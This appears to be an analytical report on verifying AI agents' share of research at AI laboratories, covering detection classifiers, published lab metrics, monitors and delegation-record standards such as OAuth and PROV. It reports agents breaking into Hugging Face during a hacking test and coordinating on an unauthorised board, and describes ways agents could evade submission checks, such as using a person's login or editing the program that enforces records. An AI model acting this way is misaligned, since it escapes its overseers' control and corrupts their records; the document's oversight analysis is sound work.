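Some of the agent studies have part of the data needed to compare agents, sweeps and human work. Ferreira and colleagues know which method produced each trial, but none of the competitors was a person. Li's records mix agent runs and sweeps, but they also lack runs chosen individually by people for comparison. In the nine-agent project, two researchers spent a week on the same problem as the agents. If Anthropic kept the researchers' records, it could compare them with the agents' runs, though two people are far too few to represent how researchers in general behave.

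A fair test would also have to use runs from laboratories and agents that were not in the classifier's training data. Otherwise the classifier might learn that one team gives its runs short names, or that one version of an agent tends to choose round numbers, and fail on runs from other teams or agents. New models appear every few months, so any measured accuracy would go out of date quickly.

### Why most flags could be wrong

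Suppose a classifier catches 90% of agent-initiated runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. How much an inspector should trust a flag depends on the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are agent-initiated.

If 1% of 10,000 runs are agent-initiated, a classifier that catches 90 of those 100 runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 also produces 495 false flags. The inspector receives 585 flags, of which only 90, about 15%, are correct.

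| Share of runs that are agent-initiated | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

If a detector flags 90% of agent-initiated runs and 5% of other runs, and a share *p* of all runs is agent-initiated, then the share of flags that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). When *p* is below about 5.3%, most flagged runs are not agent-initiated.

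The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers that detect training. About 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training. If a classifier with their error rates were used on a cluster where only 1% of runs were training, about a quarter of the runs it flagged would be training.

The better a ban on agent-initiated research works, the rarer the forbidden runs become, and the larger the share of flags that are wrong. At a laboratory that obeyed the ban completely, the classifier would still flag 500 runs in every 10,000, all of them wrongly. If checking each flag took an hour, an inspector would spend 500 hours and find no violations. A government that published such flags as violations would falsely accuse laboratories that had complied.

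Some researchers would probably be wrongly flagged more often than others. Someone who writes careful notes, works at night and edits code quickly might be flagged every week.

A flag could still be a useful reason to open a session transcript. With a base rate of 1%, about 15 in every 100 flagged runs would be agent-initiated, compared with one in every 100 runs chosen at random. An unflagged run would almost certainly not be agent-initiated, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged runs would be.

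The problem would be different under an agreement that allowed agents but limited their share of the work. If agents initiated half of the runs, most flags would be correct, but 500 of the 5,250 unflagged runs would be agent-initiated. The inspector could correct the flag count for these errors and estimate the laboratory's total number of agent-initiated runs, provided the 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate were accurate for that laboratory.

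### Judging a whole series

An inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring several flags before investigating. Suppose the 10,000 runs form 2,000 series of five, and agents started either all or none of the runs in each series. At a base rate of 1%, agents started 20 of the series. The inspector investigates a series only if the classifier flags at least three of its five runs.

If the classifier's errors are independent, three or more flags would appear in about 99% of the agents' series and about 0.1% of the others. The inspector would investigate about 20 of the agents' series and two others, so about 90% of the investigations would be justified, compared with 15% if the inspector acted on single-run flags.

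The errors would not be independent, though. If Mira wrote five versions of her code and queued them for the night, whatever misled the classifier about one run would probably mislead it about all five. In the worst case, the classifier would always give all five runs the same label. It would then flag 18 of the agents' 20 series and 99 of the other 1,980, so only 15% of the flagged series would again be the agents'. The real figure would lie somewhere between 15% and 90%, and the inspector would need a test on labelled series to find it.

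The inspector would also have to decide which runs belong together. A tracker's group field would help if the laboratory had filled it in. Otherwise the inspector could link runs that share most of their code and settings, as Mira's do. In many series, an agent would have chosen some runs and a person others, so a single verdict on the series would be partly wrong.

A series of runs can show things that a single run cannot, such as a change of direction after a bad result, or a grid search that began ten minutes after an agent's forum post suggested it. To see this, someone has to read the code changes and notes, and there may be thousands of them. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what bears on compliance, so that human inspectors would not see a laboratory's secrets. He warns that inspectors would need to make sure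 that the review took place and that nobody had manipulated the AI.

These patterns all come from habits, which a laboratory could change to hide its agents' work. Disguise is harder in the problem Rahman and Tajdari study, because training a model takes extra computation and energy that a disguise cannot remove entirely. No comparable physical limit applies to the choice of an experiment. A classifier trained on agents that nobody was trying to hide could therefore do much worse under a treaty than in testing, and it would do worst at the laboratories with the most to conceal.

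## What records laboratories have used to measure their own automation

A laboratory measuring its own automation has an advantage over an inspector because it can read every message and question its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such measurements. Most of their figures describe whole categories of work, computing or agents rather than individual runs.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

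Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure the first, it introduces the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that grades work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

According to the index, Claude "leads" (AL4) 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured, so at least 64% is at AL3.

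Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, "including Slack and other documentation". Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

"Other documentation" could include notes from an experiment tracker, but Mint doesn't mention trackers or schedulers, so the index isn't evidence that job records can measure automation.

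Messages have some advantages over job records. The scheduler's 120 rows from Mira's night don't show who chose the runs. If Mira posts "the agent tried 120 things overnight and a longer warm-up helped", a rater learns more about who chose them from that sentence than from all the rows. But if she writes "got the error down to 3.41 with a longer warm-up", the rater may well credit her with the idea. And if she posts nothing, the night's work may not appear in the index.

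The 26% also depends on what Anthropic counted. Neither Mint nor Bloomberg (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) explains whether it is a share of tasks, hours or something else. The choice can change the figure greatly. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks in a week and agents lead 26 of them. Each of those 26 would have taken a person one hour, and the agent uses 120 runs and 40 GPU-hours on it. Each of the other 74 takes five hours of a person's time, five runs and 10 GPU-hours.

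| What the team counts | Led by agents | Total | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 26 | 100 | 26% |
| Hours a person would need | 26 | 396 | 7% |
| Runs | 3,120 | 3,490 | 89% |
| GPU-hours | 1,040 | 1,780 | 58% |

If a treaty capped the agents' share at 50%, this team would be in compliance by the first two measures but not by the other two.

The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, because a fixed method would have similar flaws in both months. But part of the rise could come from staff writing about Claude more often, or from a change in the model that does the rating.

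Outsiders may eventually be able to check metrics like this one. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and expects them to monitor such metrics. An evaluator could draw 200 rated tasks at random, have people grade them from the session transcripts, and see how often those grades match the original ratings.

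### Which computing counts as AI-driven

According to the same post, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety work. The share was about 12% within the part the post calls AI-driven.

To calculate the second figure, Anthropic had to label computing by whether it served safety work and by whether AI drove it. The label for AI-driven computing is close to what an inspector needs, but neither Mint nor Business Today explains how the company assigned it. At least three rules are plausible, and they would classify Mira's night differently.

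Anthropic could have counted the jobs that agents submitted under service accounts. Mira's 40 GPU-hours would then not count as AI-driven, because the agent used her login. Anthropic could instead have applied each project's index rating to all of the project's computing, which would count all of that night's computing as AI-driven. Or it could have counted only the computing that runs the agents, which would exclude the 40 GPU-hours of training but include whatever the agent used to read results and write its transcript.

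The two percentages limit how much of the computing could have been AI-driven. If AI-driven work used a fraction *a* of all research computing, the safety work within it used 0.12*a* of the total. That cannot exceed the 0.06 that all safety work used, so *a* is at most 0.5. Both figures are approximate, and rounding could raise this limit to about 0.57. Under whatever rule Anthropic used to count work as AI-driven, AI therefore drove at most a little over half of its research computing that week. An inspector could use the same arithmetic to check a laboratory's figures against each other.

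One week is also a small sample. A few pretraining jobs can take most of a cluster's GPU time, as they did on Acme, so a single large training run could change every percentage for that week. A laboratory that could choose which week to report could also pick one with unusually favorable figures.

According to Business Today, Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and says that computing is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Press accounts differ on what the figures cover. Mint refers to "safety work", while Ghaffary refers to "safety monitoring", which would be much narrower.

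### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The figure excludes agents on other platforms. It also doesn't separate research from engineering, so an agent fixing a broken test counts the same as one choosing 120 training runs, and it doesn't show how many agents launched experiments.

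A count of agents at one moment also doesn't show how many sessions start each day. 30,000 agents at a time would mean 720,000 sessions a day if each lasted an hour, but 90,000 if each lasted eight hours. The count would also be the same whether people specified every task in detail or only set broad goals.

The figures on oversight may be more useful to an inspector. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total.

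If Mira's agent worked on such a platform, its command to submit the forty-seventh job would pass through the monitor before reaching the scheduler, unlike a command Mira typed herself in an ordinary terminal. The monitor's log could therefore distinguish the two cases that were identical in the accounting database, if the laboratory kept the log and could match its entries to job numbers. Someone would still have to read the transcript to find out who picked the 200 steps.

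Anthropic keeps transcripts at least long enough to check them again. A second monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then see about one in every one to two million. Both monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so neither is designed to catch a harmless experiment that an agent chose by itself.

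### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

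Human interventions are promising to count because each happens at a particular time and can be found in a transcript, whereas Anthropic's AL4 requires a judgement about a whole piece of work. But interventions differ in whether they change who chose the next experiment. A researcher changes that if she tells her agent to drop the warm-up and try a different optimiser, but not if she restarts a crashed program or corrects a misread instruction.

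The number of interventions also doesn't show who initiated a run. If Mira writes out all 120 settings and the agent works through them without help, there are no interventions, yet every run is human-directed. A figure for successful tasks leaves out the failures. If agents often fail without help, the share of tasks with human help will be higher among successful tasks than among all attempted tasks.

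In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that developers should compare *perplexity*, a measure that requires no record of who did the work. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in a dataset it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main dataset, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models.

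This could help verify an agreement about the pace of progress. It would not help much with an agreement about delegation, because a laboratory could lower its perplexity with more chips, more data or better ideas from either people or agents. The comparison would also require every developer to test on the same text, and each would have an incentive to train on it.

### Classifying jobs and agent logs by use

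Chan and colleagues have published the proposal closest to what an inspector would do. They suggest measuring how a company divides its computing among activities such as pretraining, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and *internal inference* (running models for the company's own use, including coding and research agents). One classifier would label the jobs submitted to the cluster, and another would label internal agent and chat logs.

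Automation is expected to shift computing towards internal inference. Internal inference has to be compared with customer use because a growing company would use more of both. If internal inference rises from 5 to 20 units of computing while customer use rises from 50 to 200, the company's growth would explain the increase. If customer use had stayed at 50, automation would be a more likely explanation.

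Chan and colleagues rate the proposal moderately to highly feasible, because companies already track computing closely to manage costs. The main work left is to build the classifiers. They also describe several limits. A more efficient model needs less computing for the same research, so the share could fall while automation rises. Market conditions and investors' demands affect how much a company spends on serving customers. Companies also organise research differently, so their categories may not match.

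Mira's night would fall into two of these categories. The 120 training runs would count as experiments, and the agent's reading and writing as internal inference. Even with correct labels from the classifiers, the inspector wouldn't know that an agent had chosen the experiments unless something linked its log to the jobs.

Several of their other metrics use records that have nothing to do with a cluster.

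| Metric | Record | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Software that categorises what is on their screens | More time directing and reviewing AI | The company changed its priorities |
| Capital share | Accounts of research spending | Computing takes a larger share of the budget | Larger training runs, or dearer chips |
| Headcount | Personnel records | Fewer researchers | A funding cycle or the job market |

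Capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing. A company that spends $800 million on computing for research and $200 million on the rest of its research has a capital share of 80%. This is the easiest of the three measures to calculate because companies already report research spending for tax purposes, but it is too coarse to identify any particular use of agents.

Headcount could even rise as a laboratory automates most of its research, because the laboratory might hire more researchers to do the rest. Chan and colleagues note that human labour may become more valuable before full automation, as long as some tasks still need people.

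Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. If one human task holds up everything else, automating it might greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and could understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data.

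### A survey of sixteen people

Surveys ask the people involved directly, so their intentions don't have to be inferred from machine records. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy.

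METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a survey of employees in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

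Five people chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one.

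The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting participants enter any percentage.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because the software developers in its earlier experiments were poorly calibrated. Measuring the effect has since become harder. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join a new experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Lower pay may also have changed who took part, and the records of how long some developers spent on each task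 were unreliable. Chan and colleagues' time-tracking metric could become similarly unreliable if researchers supervise several agents at once.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic to consider tracking how efficiently its algorithms use computing power over time and how much it spends on each input to AI research. Accounting databases could help track spending, since they already record who pays for each job.

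Another problem with using such a survey to enforce a treaty is that its questions cover what a model could do, while an agreement on delegation concerns what agents actually did. METR pointed out that progress might accelerate enormously even if people still set the overall direction and AI carried out every experiment. Employees could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a colleague even if agents chose most of the laboratory's runs.

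### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR later had much better access, analysing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for about 11 weeks from mid-August. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

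The central measurement came from test scores. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

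Computing records helped rule out another explanation for the improvement. If Anthropic had begun to expand its training runs much faster at the same time, the improvement might have had little to do with agents. This kind of check needs only computing totals, so it would work even if nobody had recorded who launched each job.

METR also used informal Slack polls. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The staff could be right despite the gap between 12 times and about twice, because a researcher might write code 12 times as fast and still wait a week for a training run. But an inspector who had only the polls could greatly overestimate the effect on the company's progress.

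*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for future models. The site is a weak source, though the list fits other accounts. None of these records would show who chose a particular run.

The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact its confidential information, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as reporting that the company redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the exact causes of the speed-up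 were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help other developers go faster.

Concern about sharing these records is reasonable, and it would apply to a treaty too, because the records that best explain a laboratory's progress are also the ones its rivals would most like to have. But access affected what METR could find. After comparing Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

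### What agents' messages can show about motive

In August, METR used more detailed records to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

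Job records could not have shown whether an agent was studying a scorer or looking for an answer key, because both activities might involve connecting to the same machine, running the same commands and using the same amount of computing. The scheduler would then record identical rows, as it did for Mira and her agent. What an agent wrote to itself or to other agents can show why it acted. But Chan and colleagues caution that models can produce misleading explanations in their reasoning, or make them up afterwards, so an investigator should check what an agent wrote against what it did next.

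## Recording that an agent acted for a person

METR could work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to do because it had their messages. For an ordinary training job, an inspector would first have to find the right transcript, and the accounting row doesn't identify it. The row lists either Mira or svc-agent-03, depending on whose login the agent used. A *delegation record* would list both, along with the authority Mira gave the agent. Web engineers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because online services often need to fetch data from one another on a user's behalf.

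### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program presents a *token*, a short and usually signed piece of data from an identity server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two kinds of result.

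Under *impersonation*, the agent receives Mira's rights, and a system that gets the agent's token cannot tell the agent from Mira. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her. Mira's agent impersonated her in the simplest way, by using her login without any exchange of tokens.

To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the identity server two tokens. The *subject token* represents Mira and the *actor token* represents the agent. The server checks both and can then issue a token that names both. If the software sends only the subject token, the result can only be impersonation. The contents of a token are a list of *claims*. For the forty-seventh job they might look like this:

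| Claim | Meaning | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | The subject, on whose behalf the request is made | mira | mira |
| act | The actor, who is using the subject's rights | (absent) | svc-agent-03 |
| scope | What the token permits | Submit jobs | Submit jobs |
| exp | When the token expires | 23:30 | 23:30 |

Mira is the subject in both columns, so a program that logs the subject but not the actor would produce the same record for both. Slurm can accept tokens in place of MUNGE, but it takes only one user name from each token. A laboratory that switched to delegation tokens and changed nothing else would still see only one name in the User field.

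Exchanging a token also leaves the original valid, so if the agent still holds Mira's subject token, it can keep impersonating her after it receives a delegation token. Tokens are short-lived, lasting a minute or an hour in the examples from Jones and colleagues, so the laboratory has to copy the claims somewhere more permanent if an inspector is to read them a year later.

The actor claim doesn't show what kind of actor it names. In the standard's example, the actor is an administrator, who could be a person helping a user. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications give no consistent way to classify actors, and proposes one. The document was an individual's draft, and that version expired on 1 November 2026.

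### Describing responsibility with PROV

PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes how something came about. That makes it closer to what an inspector needs than an OAuth token, which exists to control access. PROV has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a training run. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the word covers people and organisations as well as software.

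| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(run47, warmup200.yaml) | The run used this settings file |
| wasGeneratedBy(checkpoint47, run47) | The run produced this checkpoint |
| wasAssociatedWith(run47, svc-agent-03, instruction1) | The agent had some responsibility for the run, with Mira's instruction as its plan |
| actedOnBehalfOf(svc-agent-03, mira, run47) | The agent acted for Mira in this run |

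The last statement applies to one run. If a colleague of Mira's used svc-agent-03 for the next run, a separate statement would name the colleague, so the records would show which of the seven people who share the service account the agent acted for in each run. PROV also lets a laboratory give each party a role. It could list Mira as the person who set the goal and the agent as the one that chose the experiment.

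PROV is general enough to describe a cluster job, but somebody has to write the statements because Slurm does not produce them. PROV also cannot check whether the statements are true, so a false one about who chose the warm-up would still be valid PROV.

### Identifiers for agents

A single account name, such as svc-agent-03, may cover hundreds of agent sessions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each *instance* of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that other systems could use to look up information about that instance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that agents include identifiers in their requests to tools or service providers, which would help link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A cluster's job scheduler could be one of those tools.

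An identifier also has to be unique across all the systems being inspected. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. With local identifiers, an inspector who visited two laboratories might find an svc-agent-03 at both. Identifiers need protection too, since *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that someone could steal one.

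These are research proposals, and none sets out a format for cluster jobs. *AICID* (2026) has a working prototype that gives each AI scientist a permanent number and a public profile. The minimum record includes the base model and version, the linked human operator, and references to papers, datasets and software. These fields closely match the ones an inspector wants, but the record describes published work, so the 119 other runs behind a paper about Mira's warm-up would have no entry of their own.

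### Recording model calls and lines of code

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. It calls the record of one operation a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model, and the conversation. The agent's command to submit the forty-seventh job could appear as an operation called "execute_tool". The agent fields don't cover the person who delegated the work or the cluster job number, although a separate set of OpenTelemetry conventions has fields for Kubernetes jobs. Storing messages is optional, so Mira's instruction might be missing.

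The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, still rates the system as suitable for trials.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a format for recording which lines of code came from AI. Each record lists files and line ranges and labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model and links to the conversation, session and prompt. For the forty-seventh run, a record could show that an AI wrote the line "warmup_steps: 200" and link to the conversation that produced it. An inspector could then find the training run through the commit in its tracker entry.

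However, the format has no field for a person's name or a cluster job, although a company could add them as free-form metadata. A valid record can also contain only the word "ai" and a range of lines, with no model or conversation. If Mira dictated the 200 steps and the agent typed them, the type would probably still be "ai".

Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, reported early interest in the format and rated it "Assess". In late November the format was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Its formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, so Cursor's own example records, which use "0.1.0", would fail validation.

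| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Can name the delegating person? | Covers cluster jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Proposed internet standard | Yes | Only if the laboratory connects it to the scheduler |
| PROV | W3C standard since 2013 | Yes | Yes, if somebody writes the statements |
| Agent identifiers | Research proposals | Yes, as added information | No specific format |
| *AICID* | Early prototype | Yes | No, only published work |
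| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | In development | No agent field for it | No, only model calls and agents' actions |
| Cursor's Agent Trace | Version 0.1.0 | Only as free-form metadata | No, only code |

### Refusing jobs without a record

A laboratory could combine parts of these proposals, but its agents would leave gaps unless the record were required. The natural place to require it is at job submission, because the cluster can refuse a job that lacks the record before any training starts.

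Slurm lets a laboratory install a *job submission plugin*, which slurmctld runs on each new job before accepting it. The plugin can read the request, change some fields or reject it. If the agent's software put the ID of a delegation record in the Comment field, the plugin could do the following:

1. Find the record and check that the identity server signed it.
2. Check that the record names the login that sent the request, has not expired, and permits jobs charged to small-lm.
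3. Reject the job if any of these checks fails.
4. Otherwise, copy the ID into AdminComment, where neither Mira nor the agent can edit it.

These checks have to be quick, because a slow plugin can hold up everyone else's jobs.

The laboratory also has to decide how to treat jobs submitted from people's own logins. If only service accounts need a delegation record, an agent with Mira's credentials can avoid the rule by submitting as Mira. The laboratory could require every job to carry either a delegation record or a confirmation that software cannot produce alone, such as a touch on a physical security key. Researchers would find this annoying, probably more so if they submit many short jobs.

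Kubernetes has a similar stage, called *admission*. After the API server confirms who sent a request and that they have permission, it runs admission checks before saving the object. A laboratory could use these checks to reject any Job without a valid record ID. The server itself can check that the ID is present, but verifying a signature generally requires a separate program. If that program stops working, the server either rejects requests or lets them through unchecked, depending on the laboratory's settings.

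The check should also cover Pods and CronJobs, or an agent could avoid it by creating one of those instead. If the record ID is in the template Kubernetes uses to make the Pods, each Pod gets a copy. Each night's Pod from the nightly job would then carry a reference to the engineer's record, even after the laboratory had deleted the old audit event.

Both checks apply to jobs, and a job can contain many runs. Mira's agent could request ten GPUs for four hours and train all 120 models in one job. The plugin would check one record, and the agent could choose the other 119 runs without submitting anything more. To prevent this, the laboratory could have the training program require a record each time it opens a tracker entry, but an agent that can edit the program could remove the requirement.

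### A delegation record for the forty-seventh job

Suppose the laboratory adopts the Slurm plugin and gives the agent its own login. The invented record below uses the OAuth distinction between subject and actor, and adds the links an inspector would need to find the conversation. The *agent platform* is the software that runs the laboratory's agents.

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
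| Record ID | dr-60418 | Identity server |
| Delegating person | mira | Identity server, from her login |
| Agent | svc-agent-03, instance 7c4e | Identity server and agent platform |
| Model version | lab-model-4.2, build of 2026-09-15 | Agent platform |
| Session | s-20261006-118 | Agent platform |
| Instruction | Message 1, sent at 20:52, and its hash | Agent platform |
| Authority | Submit jobs to small-lm, up to ten GPUs at a time, until 08:00 on 7 October | Identity server, from limits Mira accepted |
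| Issued | 2026-10-06, 23:14:29 | Identity server |
| Job | 8812047 | Slurm, after accepting the job |

The *hash* is a short code computed from the text of Mira's message. If anyone later edited the message, its hash would no longer match. The record can therefore identify her exact words without containing them, which fits the advice of Jones and colleagues to put only the minimum necessary data in a token. But the laboratory must keep the transcript for as long as it keeps the record, because otherwise the inspector would have a reference to a message that nobody can read.

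An inspector who started from the accounting row could now find Mira among her six colleagues, open the right session and read what she asked for. From the model version, the inspector could also tell whether a restricted model or an older one did the work. These records depend on an identity server and an agent platform that the laboratory runs. A valid signature shows that the server issued the record, but a dishonest laboratory could have its server issue a false one.

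The presence or absence of a delegation record does not reliably show whether an agent initiated a job or a person directed it. If Mira specifies every setting and asks the agent to submit the job, the job has a delegation record even though she decided what it contained. Other cases are harder to classify.

### When a person submits the agent's choice

If Mira submits the agent's 120 settings files from her own login without reading them, the agent sends nothing to the cluster, so there are no delegation records.

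Other records can fill part of this gap. If the laboratory uses Agent Trace, settings files written by an agent should be marked as AI-written, and the inspector can search for jobs that a person submitted with those files. Mira could avoid detection by retyping the values. Catching her would require a record of everything she reads, and Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people.

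Retyping would be very slow at a large scale, though. Suppose 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported on its main internal platform, each chose 120 runs a day, and a person needed 30 seconds to enter and confirm each run. Entering those 3.6 million runs would take 30,000 hours a day, or 3,750 people working eight-hour shifts. Many of those agents may never launch a training run, but even a tenth of this work would occupy 375 people.

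The laboratory could let people confirm runs in batches, but if each batch needed a fixed list, an agent would have to choose every run in a batch before seeing any of that batch's results. It would then lose much of its advantage over a sweep. Submitting an agent's choices by hand is therefore a poor way to hide millions of experiments, though it still works well for hiding ten important ones.

### One instruction and thousands of runs

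All 120 of Mira's records would refer to the same message. A research director could give a group of agents a much broader instruction, such as "make the next model better". If the agents then did 10,000 runs, every record would correctly name the director, even though the director might never have heard of any of the experiments.

An inspector can group the records by instruction and count the runs under each one. If an instruction led to 120 runs, the inspector can read that one message, instead of 120 passages of transcript, to see whether the person fixed the settings or only stated a goal. The count alone isn't enough, because an instruction to run a 120-run grid search would also produce 120 records.

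Some messages will fall in between, such as a request to try a few longer warm-ups. The laboratory could add a *choice reference* to each record, pointing to the place in the transcript where the run's settings first appeared. This might be a message the agent wrote at 23:13 for the forty-seventh run, or one of Mira's messages for a run she dictated. An inspector could check the reference by searching the transcript, but the search would not reveal that Mira had suggested an idea in the corridor before the agent arrived at it by itself.

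The laboratory could also limit how much one instruction covers. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting a token's scope and lifetime because people or programs may abuse delegated rights. If Mira's permission expired after 50 runs, she would have to renew it twice to reach 120. That would stop the agents from running indefinitely after one vague request, but it would not show that she read anything before renewing.

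### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose a planning agent receives Mira's instruction and passes the work on warm-ups to a second agent, which has a third submit the job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions that an agent could split a harmful task among several sub-agents this way. A record that named only Mira and the third agent would omit the planner, where the idea may have originated.

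OAuth can represent the whole chain by placing one actor claim inside another. The outermost claim would name the third agent, the next would name the second, and the innermost would name the planner. But under the standard, the earlier agents are "informational only", and systems are to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. A submission check that refused jobs because a banned model appeared earlier in the chain would go against the standard.

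The chain is also not guaranteed to survive several exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating it from one exchange to the next. Their draft, which expires on 17 December 2026, proposes six formats, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it.

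Leaving a middle agent out of the record matters less if the inspector only wants to know whether a person or an agent chose the run. If Mira gave only a goal, one of the three agents chose the warm-up, so the run is agent-initiated regardless of which one did. The inspector mainly needs Mira's name and her original instruction, and the identity server could copy both into every later record so that no agent could omit them. The full chain would matter more under an agreement that banned particular models.

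A delegation chain is harder to follow when it passes through a person. For example, the planner could open ticket 318 to ask for a test of longer warm-ups, and an engineer could tell her own agent to "do ticket 318". The delegation record would start with the engineer. An inspector could trace her instruction to the ticket, but could trace the ticket to the planner only if the ticket system recorded that an agent had written it.

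Ideas can also spread between agents without delegation. If one of the nine agents in Anthropic's April project ran an experiment because of another's forum post, an accurate delegation record would not include the agent that wrote the post. A choice reference could point to the post if the laboratory had kept the forum.

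## Which fields a treaty would need to require

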